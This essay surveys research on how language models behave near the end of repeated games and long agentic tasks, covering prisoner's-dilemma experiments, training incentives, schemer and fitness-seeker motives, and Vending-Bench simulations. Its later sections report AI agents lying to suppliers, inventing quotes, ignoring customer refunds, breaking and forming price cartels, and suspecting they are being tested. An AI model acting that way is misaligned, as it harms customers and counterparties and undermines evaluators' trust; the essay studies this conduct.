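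An instance can protect its copies' standing without regarding them as itself, just as a person can care about colleagues without believing she is them. Concern for the next user, or a dislike of lying, would restrain the instance from defecting just as well.

### The developer has a future

If a model misleads its users, they can switch to a competitor next month, whichever instance was at fault. The developer is therefore in a repeated game even if no instance is, and it can retrain or withdraw a model that drives customers away.

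The developer cannot motivate instances the way organisations motivate staff. In Cremer's organisation, juniors worked because they expected to benefit as seniors a year later. An instance has no later period in which to benefit, so the developer has to shape the model's policy in advance.

For reputation to restrain a developer, customers must also be able to connect bad conduct with that developer. Hu and colleagues point out that a company selling an AI agent can change the underlying model, its instructions or its tools while keeping the same name and good ratings. A company with bad ratings can relaunch its agent under a new name. But Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most of the agents rely on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The few developers behind these agents may therefore remain even as the agents' names change, and a fault in one family of models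 can affect many products.

The developer's interests don't fully match the user's, either. A company that cares only about its reputation has a strong reason to train away deceptions that customers will discover, but much less reason to deal with those they will never notice.

### What training leaves behind

The developer's incentives affect an instance through training that took place before the conversation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person, another model or an automatic test scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. During a later ordinary conversation, the instance receives no score and its weights stay the same, but it still behaves in the ways that the earlier scores made likely.

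A selfish player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates to earn future rewards, but a trained model may cooperate because it was rewarded for it in training, so having no future rounds need not change its behaviour. Similarly, someone who learned as a child to hand in lost wallets may do so in a foreign city she will never visit again.

Researchers disagree about what kind of motive training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* contrasts the view that powerful models will learn to pursue reward for its own sake with the view that reward "chisels" context-dependent habits into them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could do equally well in training. A fitness-seeker pursues high scores or something closely linked to them, such as keeping its way of behaving in use. A schemer wants to keep its way of behaving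 in use for some further end. A model might instead have a patchwork of other motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

Suppose a model learned in training to report truthfully how many invoices it had checked. A fitness-seeker would have no reason to be truthful in a conversation that nobody scores, but it could rarely be sure that nobody was scoring. A schemer would be truthful as long as that helped keep the model in use. A model with a patchwork of motives might simply have a general tendency to be truthful. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concludes that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use.

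For a fitness-seeker, the final round is the last graded answer, wherever the conversation ends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, because keeping track of the grader works under almost any scoring rule. If so, telling a model that nobody will score its answer should affect it more than telling it that the conversation is about to end.

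Training directly pressures a model to care about a certain period, which need not match a conversation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this period the "incentivized episode" in *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023). If the grader scores each reply separately, the model gets no reward for making a sacrifice now to improve a later reply, but it does if the grader scores a whole software project. A company could also base the score on whether users came back the following week. The model might then learn to protect its relationship with a user, even though no instance would remember it, but it might also learn to flatter.

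Training a model on short episodes doesn't guarantee that it will have a short time horizon. Carlsmith considers how a model might develop goals that extend beyond the period for which training rewards it.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

AI researchers often call a system myopic if it disregards the future. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three meanings of the word and examines which apply to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large amount of text.

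| Kind of myopia | Meaning | Does pretraining encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The model does not think about the future | No |
| Value myopia | The model gives no weight to later results | No, within a single text |
| Consequence-blindness | The model ignores the effects of its own choices | Yes, if people wrote the text |

Pretraining encourages a model to predict further ahead than the next word, because that word often depends on what will happen later. In a written record of a chess game, for example, a model can better predict a strong player's next move if it works out how the opponent will reply.

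Training also rewards preparation for later words, because the algorithm adjusts the model's calculations early in a text partly according to how useful they are later on. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". In informal experiments, researchers removed the incentive for such preparation from models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest model performed almost as well as before, but performance dropped more in larger models.

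Training a model to predict existing text makes it consequence-blind because its predictions can't change that text. Whatever the model predicts about a chess game from 1950, the players' moves stay the same, so training can't reward it for influencing them. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's own answers determine what happens next and what score it receives.

The argument for a permanent final round requires an unusual combination of these traits. The model must think far enough ahead to predict the end of the conversation and must choose its replies for their effects, yet give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. A cognitively myopic model would not predict the end. A consequence-blind model might write what a cheat would write, but not in order to gain anything. However, a model's preparation for later words in the same text does not show that it gives any weight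 to the next conversation. A myopic training goal does not ensure a myopic model either, since training can produce something other than what its designers intended.

### Four accounts of what a model will do

An instance might pursue its own interests within the conversation. Three other accounts could explain its behaviour near the end without assuming it has such interests.

Training may have given a language model a fixed disposition. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code start to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly adds such flaws is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely.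 Models do not start to express this wish if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. By the same logic, training that rewards careful, honest work may produce a conscientious Assistant, who would check the last invoice as carefully as the first.

The Assistant may also imitate people more closely than its developer intended. Marks and colleagues report that when they asked a Claude model why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A model trained on so much human writing might also put in less effort near the end of a job. But people behave differently near different endings. In experiments by Effron and colleagues, people cheated on their last coin flip, while the ArcheAge players who stayed until the shutdown sent each other more messages. A model that imitates people might therefore respond differently to the end of a money game and to a farewell.

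Finally, training text contains many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that recognises a ten-round game may recall the textbook answer, which is to defect in every round. An experimenter could test for this by presenting the same payoffs as a story about two farmers who share a well. A model relying on recall should be less likely to give the textbook answer if it no longer recognises the game, whereas a self-interested model that understood the payoffs should play as before.

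The table compares the four accounts in three situations. With an announced ending, both players know from the start which round is the last. With a hidden ending, the game can stop after any round. With added memory, the model has a record of earlier conversations with the same partner and can expect the partner to remember this one. *The Memory Curse* links longer recall to less cooperation.

| Account | Announced ending | Hidden ending | Added memory |
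|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest within the conversation | Defects in the last round, and earlier if it expects the partner to defect | Cooperates if another round is likely enough | Cooperates more, but only if it treats later conversations as its own future |
| Fixed disposition | Behaves as it would in any other round | Behaves as it would with an announced ending | Uses the extra information but is no more or less willing to cooperate |
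| Imitation of people | Cooperates at first and stops shortly before the end | Mostly cooperates, perhaps less as the game goes on | Favours partners who treated it well and holds grudges against others |
| Recall of the textbook solution | Defects from the first round if it recognises the game | Uses a known strategy such as tit for tat if the stated δ is high | Changes little unless the prompt describes a repeated game |

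## How do language models play when the last round is announced?

Some models cooperate as readily in an announced last round as in the round before. Others abruptly stop cooperating, and a few hardly cooperate in any round. The pattern differs between developers and between versions of the same model, and it probably depends on the goal given in the prompt.

### Ten rounds, known from the start

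The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. These included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt described the payoffs in words, listed all earlier moves, and gave the current round and the total number of rounds. Neutral letters such as J and F replaced "cooperate" and "defect".

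The table gives the share of games in which some of the models cooperated in a particular round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
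| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Four of these models cooperated more often in the last round than experienced human players, who cooperated in 0–27% of last rounds in the earlier experiments that Embrey and colleagues collected.

The 57% for Claude Opus 4.6 is an average over very different opponents. The strongest models Affonso tested played only against simple scripts, never against another model. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripts, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit for tat. Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games against these scripts.

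A model that copies its partner will defect in many last rounds just because the partner defected in round nine. Opus 4.6 comes close to copying. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent had defected. Let x be the share of opponents that cooperated in round nine. If Opus 4.6 kept to its usual habits in round ten, it would cooperate in

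92.8x + 4.5(1 − x)

per cent of games, which comes to 56.9% when x is 59%. Opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds one to nine on average, and cooperation was lower towards the end, so 59% in round nine is plausible. The 57% may therefore contain no last-round defection at all. The nearly identical rates in rounds nine and ten point the same way.

Affonso's rates also combine four prisoner's dilemmas with public goods games and a game in which two players draw on a shared resource and lose everything if they take too much. Taking as much as is safe in that game isn't a betrayal in the same sense as defecting on a cooperative partner. A summary figure labels the overall cooperation rates as prisoner's dilemma rates, but according to the supplement, they include all the cooperation games.

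Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none of the 61 in round ten. This is a clear last-period effect that pooling can't explain, because the same model changed its behaviour within the same games. The scripts it played against had no special rule for the last round, so the change came from the model and not from its opponents.

Unlike experienced people, Gemini 3 Pro did not start defecting earlier. Its cooperation rate was the same in round nine as in round eight. People learn to defect earlier by meeting partners who betray them, but the model began every game with no memory of previous games, so it had no chance to learn this.

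The models also wrote short explanations of their choices. Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues modelled. The recent Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in round ten. Affonso takes this as a sign that they value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction to such choices. Written explanations are weak evidence either way, since a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

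GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3% of games in every round, although its opponents included other language models and copies of itself. It looks the same as Gemini 3 Pro in round ten, but the earlier rounds show that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less because the game was ending, whereas GPT-5 Nano had hardly cooperated from the start.

These habits can change from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, but Sonnet 4.6 showed no drop. Among OpenAI's small models, the overall cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Results for one version are therefore a poor guide to the next. The figures for the strongest models are also rough, because each model played against every script only once per game.

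### A model that ignores the last round

A selfish player should respond to both an open-ended game and a known last round, but a model may respond to only one. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, in a public goods game similar to Andreoni's. Each of four players received 20 tokens per round. Every token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player lost 0.6 tokens by giving one.

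Teo told some players that the game would last ten rounds and others that after each round there was an 80% chance of another. The largest model trained to follow instructions gave between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens in the open-ended version, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. Smaller models trained to follow instructions, and models of every size that had received only pretraining, gave about the same in both versions.

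The largest model's response makes sense in theory, even though the open-ended game lasts only five rounds on average. If all four players give everything, each earns 32 tokens per round. A player who keeps everything earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens once, and 20 per round after the others stop giving. Giving therefore pays when

32/(1 − δ) ≥ 44 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 1/2. An 80% chance of continuing is more than enough, whereas in the ten-round game a selfish player who applies backward induction gives nothing.

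But when Teo added a sentence announcing the final round, the same model still gave its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, which Teo treats as noise. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of generosity associated with the type of game and keeps to it, without inferring what its position in the game implies.

An inconsistency in Teo's published prompt weakens the test. The prompt says there will be ten rounds, lists the results of only two, and then says that the current round is the last. A model that kept track of the rounds might not play as if it were.

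Teo suggests that backward induction may require a more capable model than any of these. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because in Affonso's results Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated as much in round ten as in round nine, while the older GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped cooperating in round ten.

### Making the end more likely

An experimenter can also shorten the horizon without fixing a last round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models and ten scripted strategies played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the chance that the game would end after each round and an instruction for the models to maximise their total score.

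The threshold for cooperation at these payoffs is a 50% chance that the game ends, so selfish players can cooperate when that chance is 10% or 25% but should defect when it is 75%.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from doing so. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance of the game ending but still cooperated in order to build trust.

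The 96% comes from only 194 choices because GPT-4o mini lasted two phases of the tournament. After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones.

Both models cooperated less when Affonso told them exactly how long the game would last. In those ten-round games, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of rounds and GPT-4o mini in 50%. Games with a 10% chance of ending after each round have about the same average length, so knowing the end may have reduced cooperation, but the opponents, prompts and mix of games also differed.

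In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment on random and fixed endings with six models: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the random version, a die roll after each round decided whether the game went on.

| Average length | People, dice | People, fixed length | Models, dice | Models, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
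| 1 round | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 rounds | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 rounds | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

When the average length is one round, there is never a second round, so the dice game and the fixed game are the same. People played the two almost identically, but the models cooperated twice as often in the dice version.

The two Claude models account for nearly all of this gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time in the one-round dice game and 37.5% of the time in the fixed version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 62.5% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than 10% of the time in every version.

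Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about possible future rounds prompts some models to cooperate even when no future round is possible. If so, the gaps in the longer games may also come partly from the wording. The percentages are averages over all rounds, so they don't show whether cooperation fell in the last round.

### What the models were told to aim for

In one-shot games, newer models can be much less cooperative than Affonso's last rounds suggest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. All the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about 20% of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other three.

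Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part in both experiments, defected consistently in the one-shot games but cooperated in 32% of Affonso's last rounds. The incentive to defect is the same in both situations, so it can't explain the difference.

One likely difference between the experiments is the goal set for the models. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Affonso's sample prompt contains only the rules and a request for a choice. The prompts in the other experiments varied too.

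| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Possible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Affonso | None in the sample prompt | Exactly ten rounds |
| Teo | None in the neutral version | Ten rounds, or an 80% chance of another |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Maximise total score | A 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending |
| Zheng and colleagues | Play as a student who is paid for points | One, two or four rounds, or a die roll |
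| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise own points | One round, or an 80% chance of another |

A model that defects after being told to maximise its own points is doing what the user asked. The result shows that it can work out what a selfish player should do, but not how it would treat a partner without that instruction.

The history of play could also matter, because by round ten Sonnet 4.5's opponent had often cooperated in all nine earlier rounds, while in a one-shot game the model had no information about the other player.

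The goal a model is given doesn't alone determine how it plays. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout Affonso's games even though it wasn't told to be selfish, and GPT-4o mini cooperated even though Payne and Alloui-Cros told it to maximise its score. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the goal by running the same ten-round game with and without such an instruction. Affonso planned to vary the goals and cover stories but didn't do so on a large scale.

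### Giving selfish players a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether the models would cooperate if the rules made it worthwhile. They tried four changes:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see a new partner's recent record.
- **Mediators:** players can let a neutral program choose for them. The program might, for example, cooperate only if everyone else uses it too.
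- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0% is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-shot game, no change | 7% |
| Reputation, with records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's record only | 32% |
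| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediators | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The increase in cooperation with repetition suggests that the models had defected in the one-shot games partly because there were no later rounds. Their most common explanations for cooperating under the new rules were also about their own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation differed little between a 70%, 80% and 90% chance of another round. That is reasonable for a selfish player, since all three are above the threshold for cooperation, which is again 50% in this version.

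Mediators and contracts are especially useful in a final round because they don't depend on later rounds. A player who knows the round is the last has no reputation to protect, but still loses money by breaking a contract that penalises defection.

Selfish behaviour can even help these rules work. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. The share of the possible gain rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediators and contracts, but fell to 2% without any change to the rules.

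A prompt can also encourage a model to think about the long term. Tewolde and colleagues mention this as one way to make models more cooperative, but object that it depends on users or developers choosing to add such prompts.

### A last round that the players don't know about

Researchers can fix a game's last round and still learn nothing about last-round behaviour. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) show how this can happen in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which corrects their own earlier work. Seven models had played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which they could send each other messages and make promises. In the first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared the results with the backward-induction prediction.

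The comparison was withdrawn after a check showed that the prompts gave the current round but never the total. A model in round 15 could not know that the game was about to end, so the prediction of end-game defection did not apply. Cooperation was about 95% in the first two rounds and 90% in rounds 11 to 15. These figures show that the models kept cooperating in a long game, but not whether they would have cooperated in a round they knew was the last.

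A recording error in the original data also made cooperation among the seven models appear to fall to 76%. One model, Kimi K2, often used up its output limit before giving an answer, and the software recorded the empty answers as defections. This affected 1,498 of its 1,920 moves.

The corrected results can still be compared with Affonso's, because GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in both experiments. They cooperated in 6% and 8% of rounds when Affonso told them the length. In the 15-round games, all seven models averaged about 90%, so these two must have cooperated far more often there. Hiding the end may have contributed to the difference, and so may the messages and promises.

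### Could the models be recalling textbook answers?

Some of these choices may be textbook answers memorised in training. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that the game may be overrepresented in the models' training data. Affonso hid the names of the moves, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

GPT-5 Nano's constant defection fits the standard answer. In its explanations, the model also used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did. This could mean it was repeating a learned answer, but a model that worked out the answer for itself might use the same word.

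Recall could equally explain why Gemini 3 Pro didn't defect until round ten. Game theory books describe players who build a reputation and defect at the end, as well as players who defect throughout. A model that recalls these books could reproduce either pattern.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models can't rely so easily on memory when games end at random and some opponents are other language models. These conditions make it harder to recall the best reply to a particular opponent. But textbooks give the general advice to defect when a game is likely to end soon, and Gemini 2.5 Flash could have followed it without calculating anything.

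Less familiar games offer a better test. In the traveller's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues included, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If both name $5, each receives $5. If one names $4 instead, that player receives $6 and the other receives $2. The same reasoning favours $3 over $4 and $2 over $3, so selfish players end up with $2 each. The newer models mostly chose $2, as this reasoning predicts. They may have worked it out from the payoffs or recalled the game's textbook solution.

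Rewording a game can also change how a model plays, even when the incentives stay the same. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a shorter or more formal description raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 59%. How a model plays under one description may therefore not predict how it behaves under another, especially in an everyday task that doesn't look like a game.

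### How well do the four accounts do?

The table lists each main result with the account from the previous section that fits it best. The four accounts are self-interest within the conversation, a fixed disposition, imitation of people, and recall of the textbook solution.

| Result | Best fit | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperate as much in round ten as in round nine | Fixed disposition to cooperate with cooperators | They did not consider the end |
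| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stop cooperating in round ten | Self-interest | Imitation of people, or recall of advice to defect last |
| GPT-5 Nano defects throughout | Textbook recall | Fixed disposition to defect |
| The largest Qwen 2.5 model gives more in an open-ended game but ignores the last round | None of the four fits well | A confusing final-round prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash defects when the game will probably end soon | Self-interest, as instructed | Textbook recall |
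| GPT-4o mini cooperates even when the game will probably end soon | Fixed disposition | Poor reasoning about the odds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperates more in a one-round game when a die decides the end | None of the four fits well | A response to wording |
| Newer models defect in one-shot games and cooperate more when the rules reward it | Self-interest, as instructed | Textbook recall |

Models given the same ten-round games behaved very differently, and different habits from training are a more likely explanation than any single cause. Self-interest fits several results, but in most of these the models had been prompted to pursue it. Gemini 3 Pro is the main exception, since Affonso's sample prompt set no such goal.

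The idea that the models imitate people has the least support. In Teo's comparison data, human players gave 0.91 tokens less with each round, while Qwen models of every size gave slightly more on average as the game went on. Zheng and colleagues told their models to play as university students, but the models reacted to the dice in a one-round game, where people did not.

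## Do longer tasks and lasting memory change how models behave?

The evidence doesn't clearly show that models behave well until late in a long task, or that remembering past dealings makes them more cooperative. We would expect both if models defect because nothing follows the conversation. In a simulated year of business, one model betrayed its rivals as soon as they had agreed to cooperate. In games of up to 500 rounds, models that could see more of the earlier rounds often cooperated less.

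### A year of selling drinks

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for one year. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, gives the model $500 and scores it on its bank balance at the end. The model must find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, so the task is far longer than a ten-round game.

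In the Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other. In July 2026 the competitors were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each knew that its rivals were AI models, but not which was which, because they used human pseudonyms.

All three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to the news site TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol soon proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

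Сизов (2026) describes what followed in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian summary of the same story. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but told Sol it would not report the matter, and later matched the price of $2.14. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

The end of the year can hardly explain Sol's price cut. Its rivals still had time to retaliate, and did.

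The incentives offer a better explanation. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each of the three models sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents each and earns $19.50 a day. If Sol cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 that day at a profit of 64 cents each and earns $57.60, which is $38.10 more. If its rivals then match the new price, Sol earns $19.20 a day, only 30 cents less than under the agreement. Those losses would take 127 days to cancel the first day's gain. Undercutting is therefore profitable if Sol expects the agreement to collapse within about four months anyway. If the rivals instead cut their prices to $1.50 and kept them there, Sol would lose the whole $19.50 a day, which would cancel the gain within two days.

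So a model can have good reason to break such an agreement early in the year if it expects a mild response or doesn't trust the others to keep their word.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These totals don't show when in the year the breaches occurred. If Opus's 11 were spread evenly, about one would fall in the last 30 days. Four or more in that month would be unlikely to occur by chance and would suggest a last-period effect. An observer would still have to check how many truces were in force then, since more truces would give the model more chances to break one.

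A change near the end of the year would not always be defection, either. The score is the final bank balance, so stock still unsold on the last day counts for nothing. A sensible manager would therefore stop ordering shortly before the end, without cheating anyone.

Breaking a price agreement is defection towards the rivals, because all of them would earn more if they kept to it. But the agreement makes customers pay more and would be illegal in many countries, so a model that refused to join would be behaving better than one that joined and stayed loyal.

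### Cheating that carries no penalty

Opus 5's treatment of customers is easier to judge. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5% of the roughly $7,400 that TechFeed reports it finished with. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that, with no clear penalty, ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes).

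That reasoning applies equally on the first day and the last. If nobody punishes a seller for ignoring complaints, a selfish seller ignores them however much time is left. The model had a long future in the task, but how it treated customers did not affect that future. The management did not deter it either. According to Сизов, the management answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, and it never stepped in.

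Opus 5 at one point recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes, so ignorance of the rules alone does not explain its behaviour. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* points out that a model may be able to explain the consequences of an action yet give that knowledge little weight when it chooses what to do, especially after working for a long time to overcome an obstacle. Such a model could break rules late in a task because of the work it had already done, whether or not the task was about to end.

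The instruction to make money must explain part of this behaviour, because honesty costs money in the simulation and the score measures only money. A model that cheats is partly doing what it was asked to do, as in the matrix games where the prompt told models to maximise their own points. But the reports from Andon Labs and TechRepublic show that models given the same task have behaved very differently.

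| Model | Towards rivals | Towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined price cartels, but less than earlier models | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started price collusion | Lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 truces | Invented quotes and paid almost no refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke two truces | Paid $655 in refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No collusion | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
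| GPT-6 Sol | No collusion | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | No collusion | Hid duplicate shipments |

Conduct can change quickly between versions of the Claude models. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported better behaviour but lower earnings. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. By September, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three newest models had stopped colluding, but all deceived suppliers.

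All these models had one simulated year and the same goal of ending it with a large balance, so neither the ending nor the goal can explain why they behaved differently. Differences in training are the more likely cause, although each model played only a few runs, and in the Arena its behavior also depended on which rivals it met.

### Knowing that the shop isn't real

A model that believes its customers are imaginary may see no harm in keeping their money. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report published by 新智元 in November, described how Claude Fable 5.2 spent a year running a simulated vending machine and suspecting that it was in a test. It recalled details from the paper about the simulation, such as that each product has a reference price and a basic level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly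 right, since the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and sudden demands for refunds.

Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. In this case, suspicion went together with timid rather than ruthless trading. A suspicious model could also cheat more freely, so an experimenter can't correct for suspicion by assuming that real-world conduct would be better or worse by a fixed amount.

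Suspicion of being tested also changes a model's time horizon. If a model treats the simulation as real, the business ends on day 365 and nobody can punish it afterwards. A model that thinks it is in a test may expect someone to read the record after that day. If it is trying to earn the evaluators' approval, it has a reason to behave well to the end, and if it is trying only to maximise the score, it has a reason to raise the balance by any means from the start. In neither case would it cooperate at first and defect late, as experienced laboratory players do.

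### Does more memory help?

Unlike the vending simulation, *The Memory Curse* varies what the models remember. The experimenters used seven models with publicly available weights and had two or three copies of the same model play each other in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma from the previous section, and a trust game, in which players gain by relying on each other but risk exploitation.

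The models could see the moves from a fixed number of past rounds, ranging from none to 80, while everything else stayed the same. The prompt always gave a 99% chance of another round with the same partners, so a model could expect 99 more rounds on average. No last round was announced. If cooperation depended only on how many more rounds the players expected, the length of the visible history should have made little difference once they could see enough to reward and punish each other.

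The table shows how often models cooperated in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Game and model | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 10% |
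| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 98% | 98% |

The first two columns support the final-round view. Players who can't see earlier moves can't reward or punish each other, so each round is in effect a one-shot game, even though another will almost certainly follow. Most models cooperated little when they couldn't see earlier moves and far more once they could see two rounds.

But missing memory alone did not make the models defect. All these figures come from models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing. When they chose without doing so, four of the seven cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma, even with no history. The same four had cooperated in only 36–82% of rounds when they reasoned first. Some models therefore tend to cooperate even without the prospect of future rounds, and reasoning before they choose can weaken that tendency.

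Beyond a few rounds, showing models more history often reduced cooperation. It declined in 18 of the 28 combinations as the visible history grew, and stayed at 95% or above from two rounds upward in the other ten. Some declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game, but in other cases cooperation collapsed, as it did for the two GPT-OSS models in the table.

### Why old rounds matter

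One likely cause is that a long memory keeps old defections in view. Suppose something goes wrong in 2% of rounds, perhaps because a model misreads the game. A player who sees two rounds will have a defection in view only 4% of the time. A player who sees 80 will have at least one in view

1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 80%

of the time. If the sight of a defection sometimes leads to retaliation, the retaliation joins the record and makes more of it likely.

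The experimenters tested whether the content of the history mattered or just its length. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, so the length of the prompt alone did not cause the decline. The recovery was smaller when they left in more real rounds.

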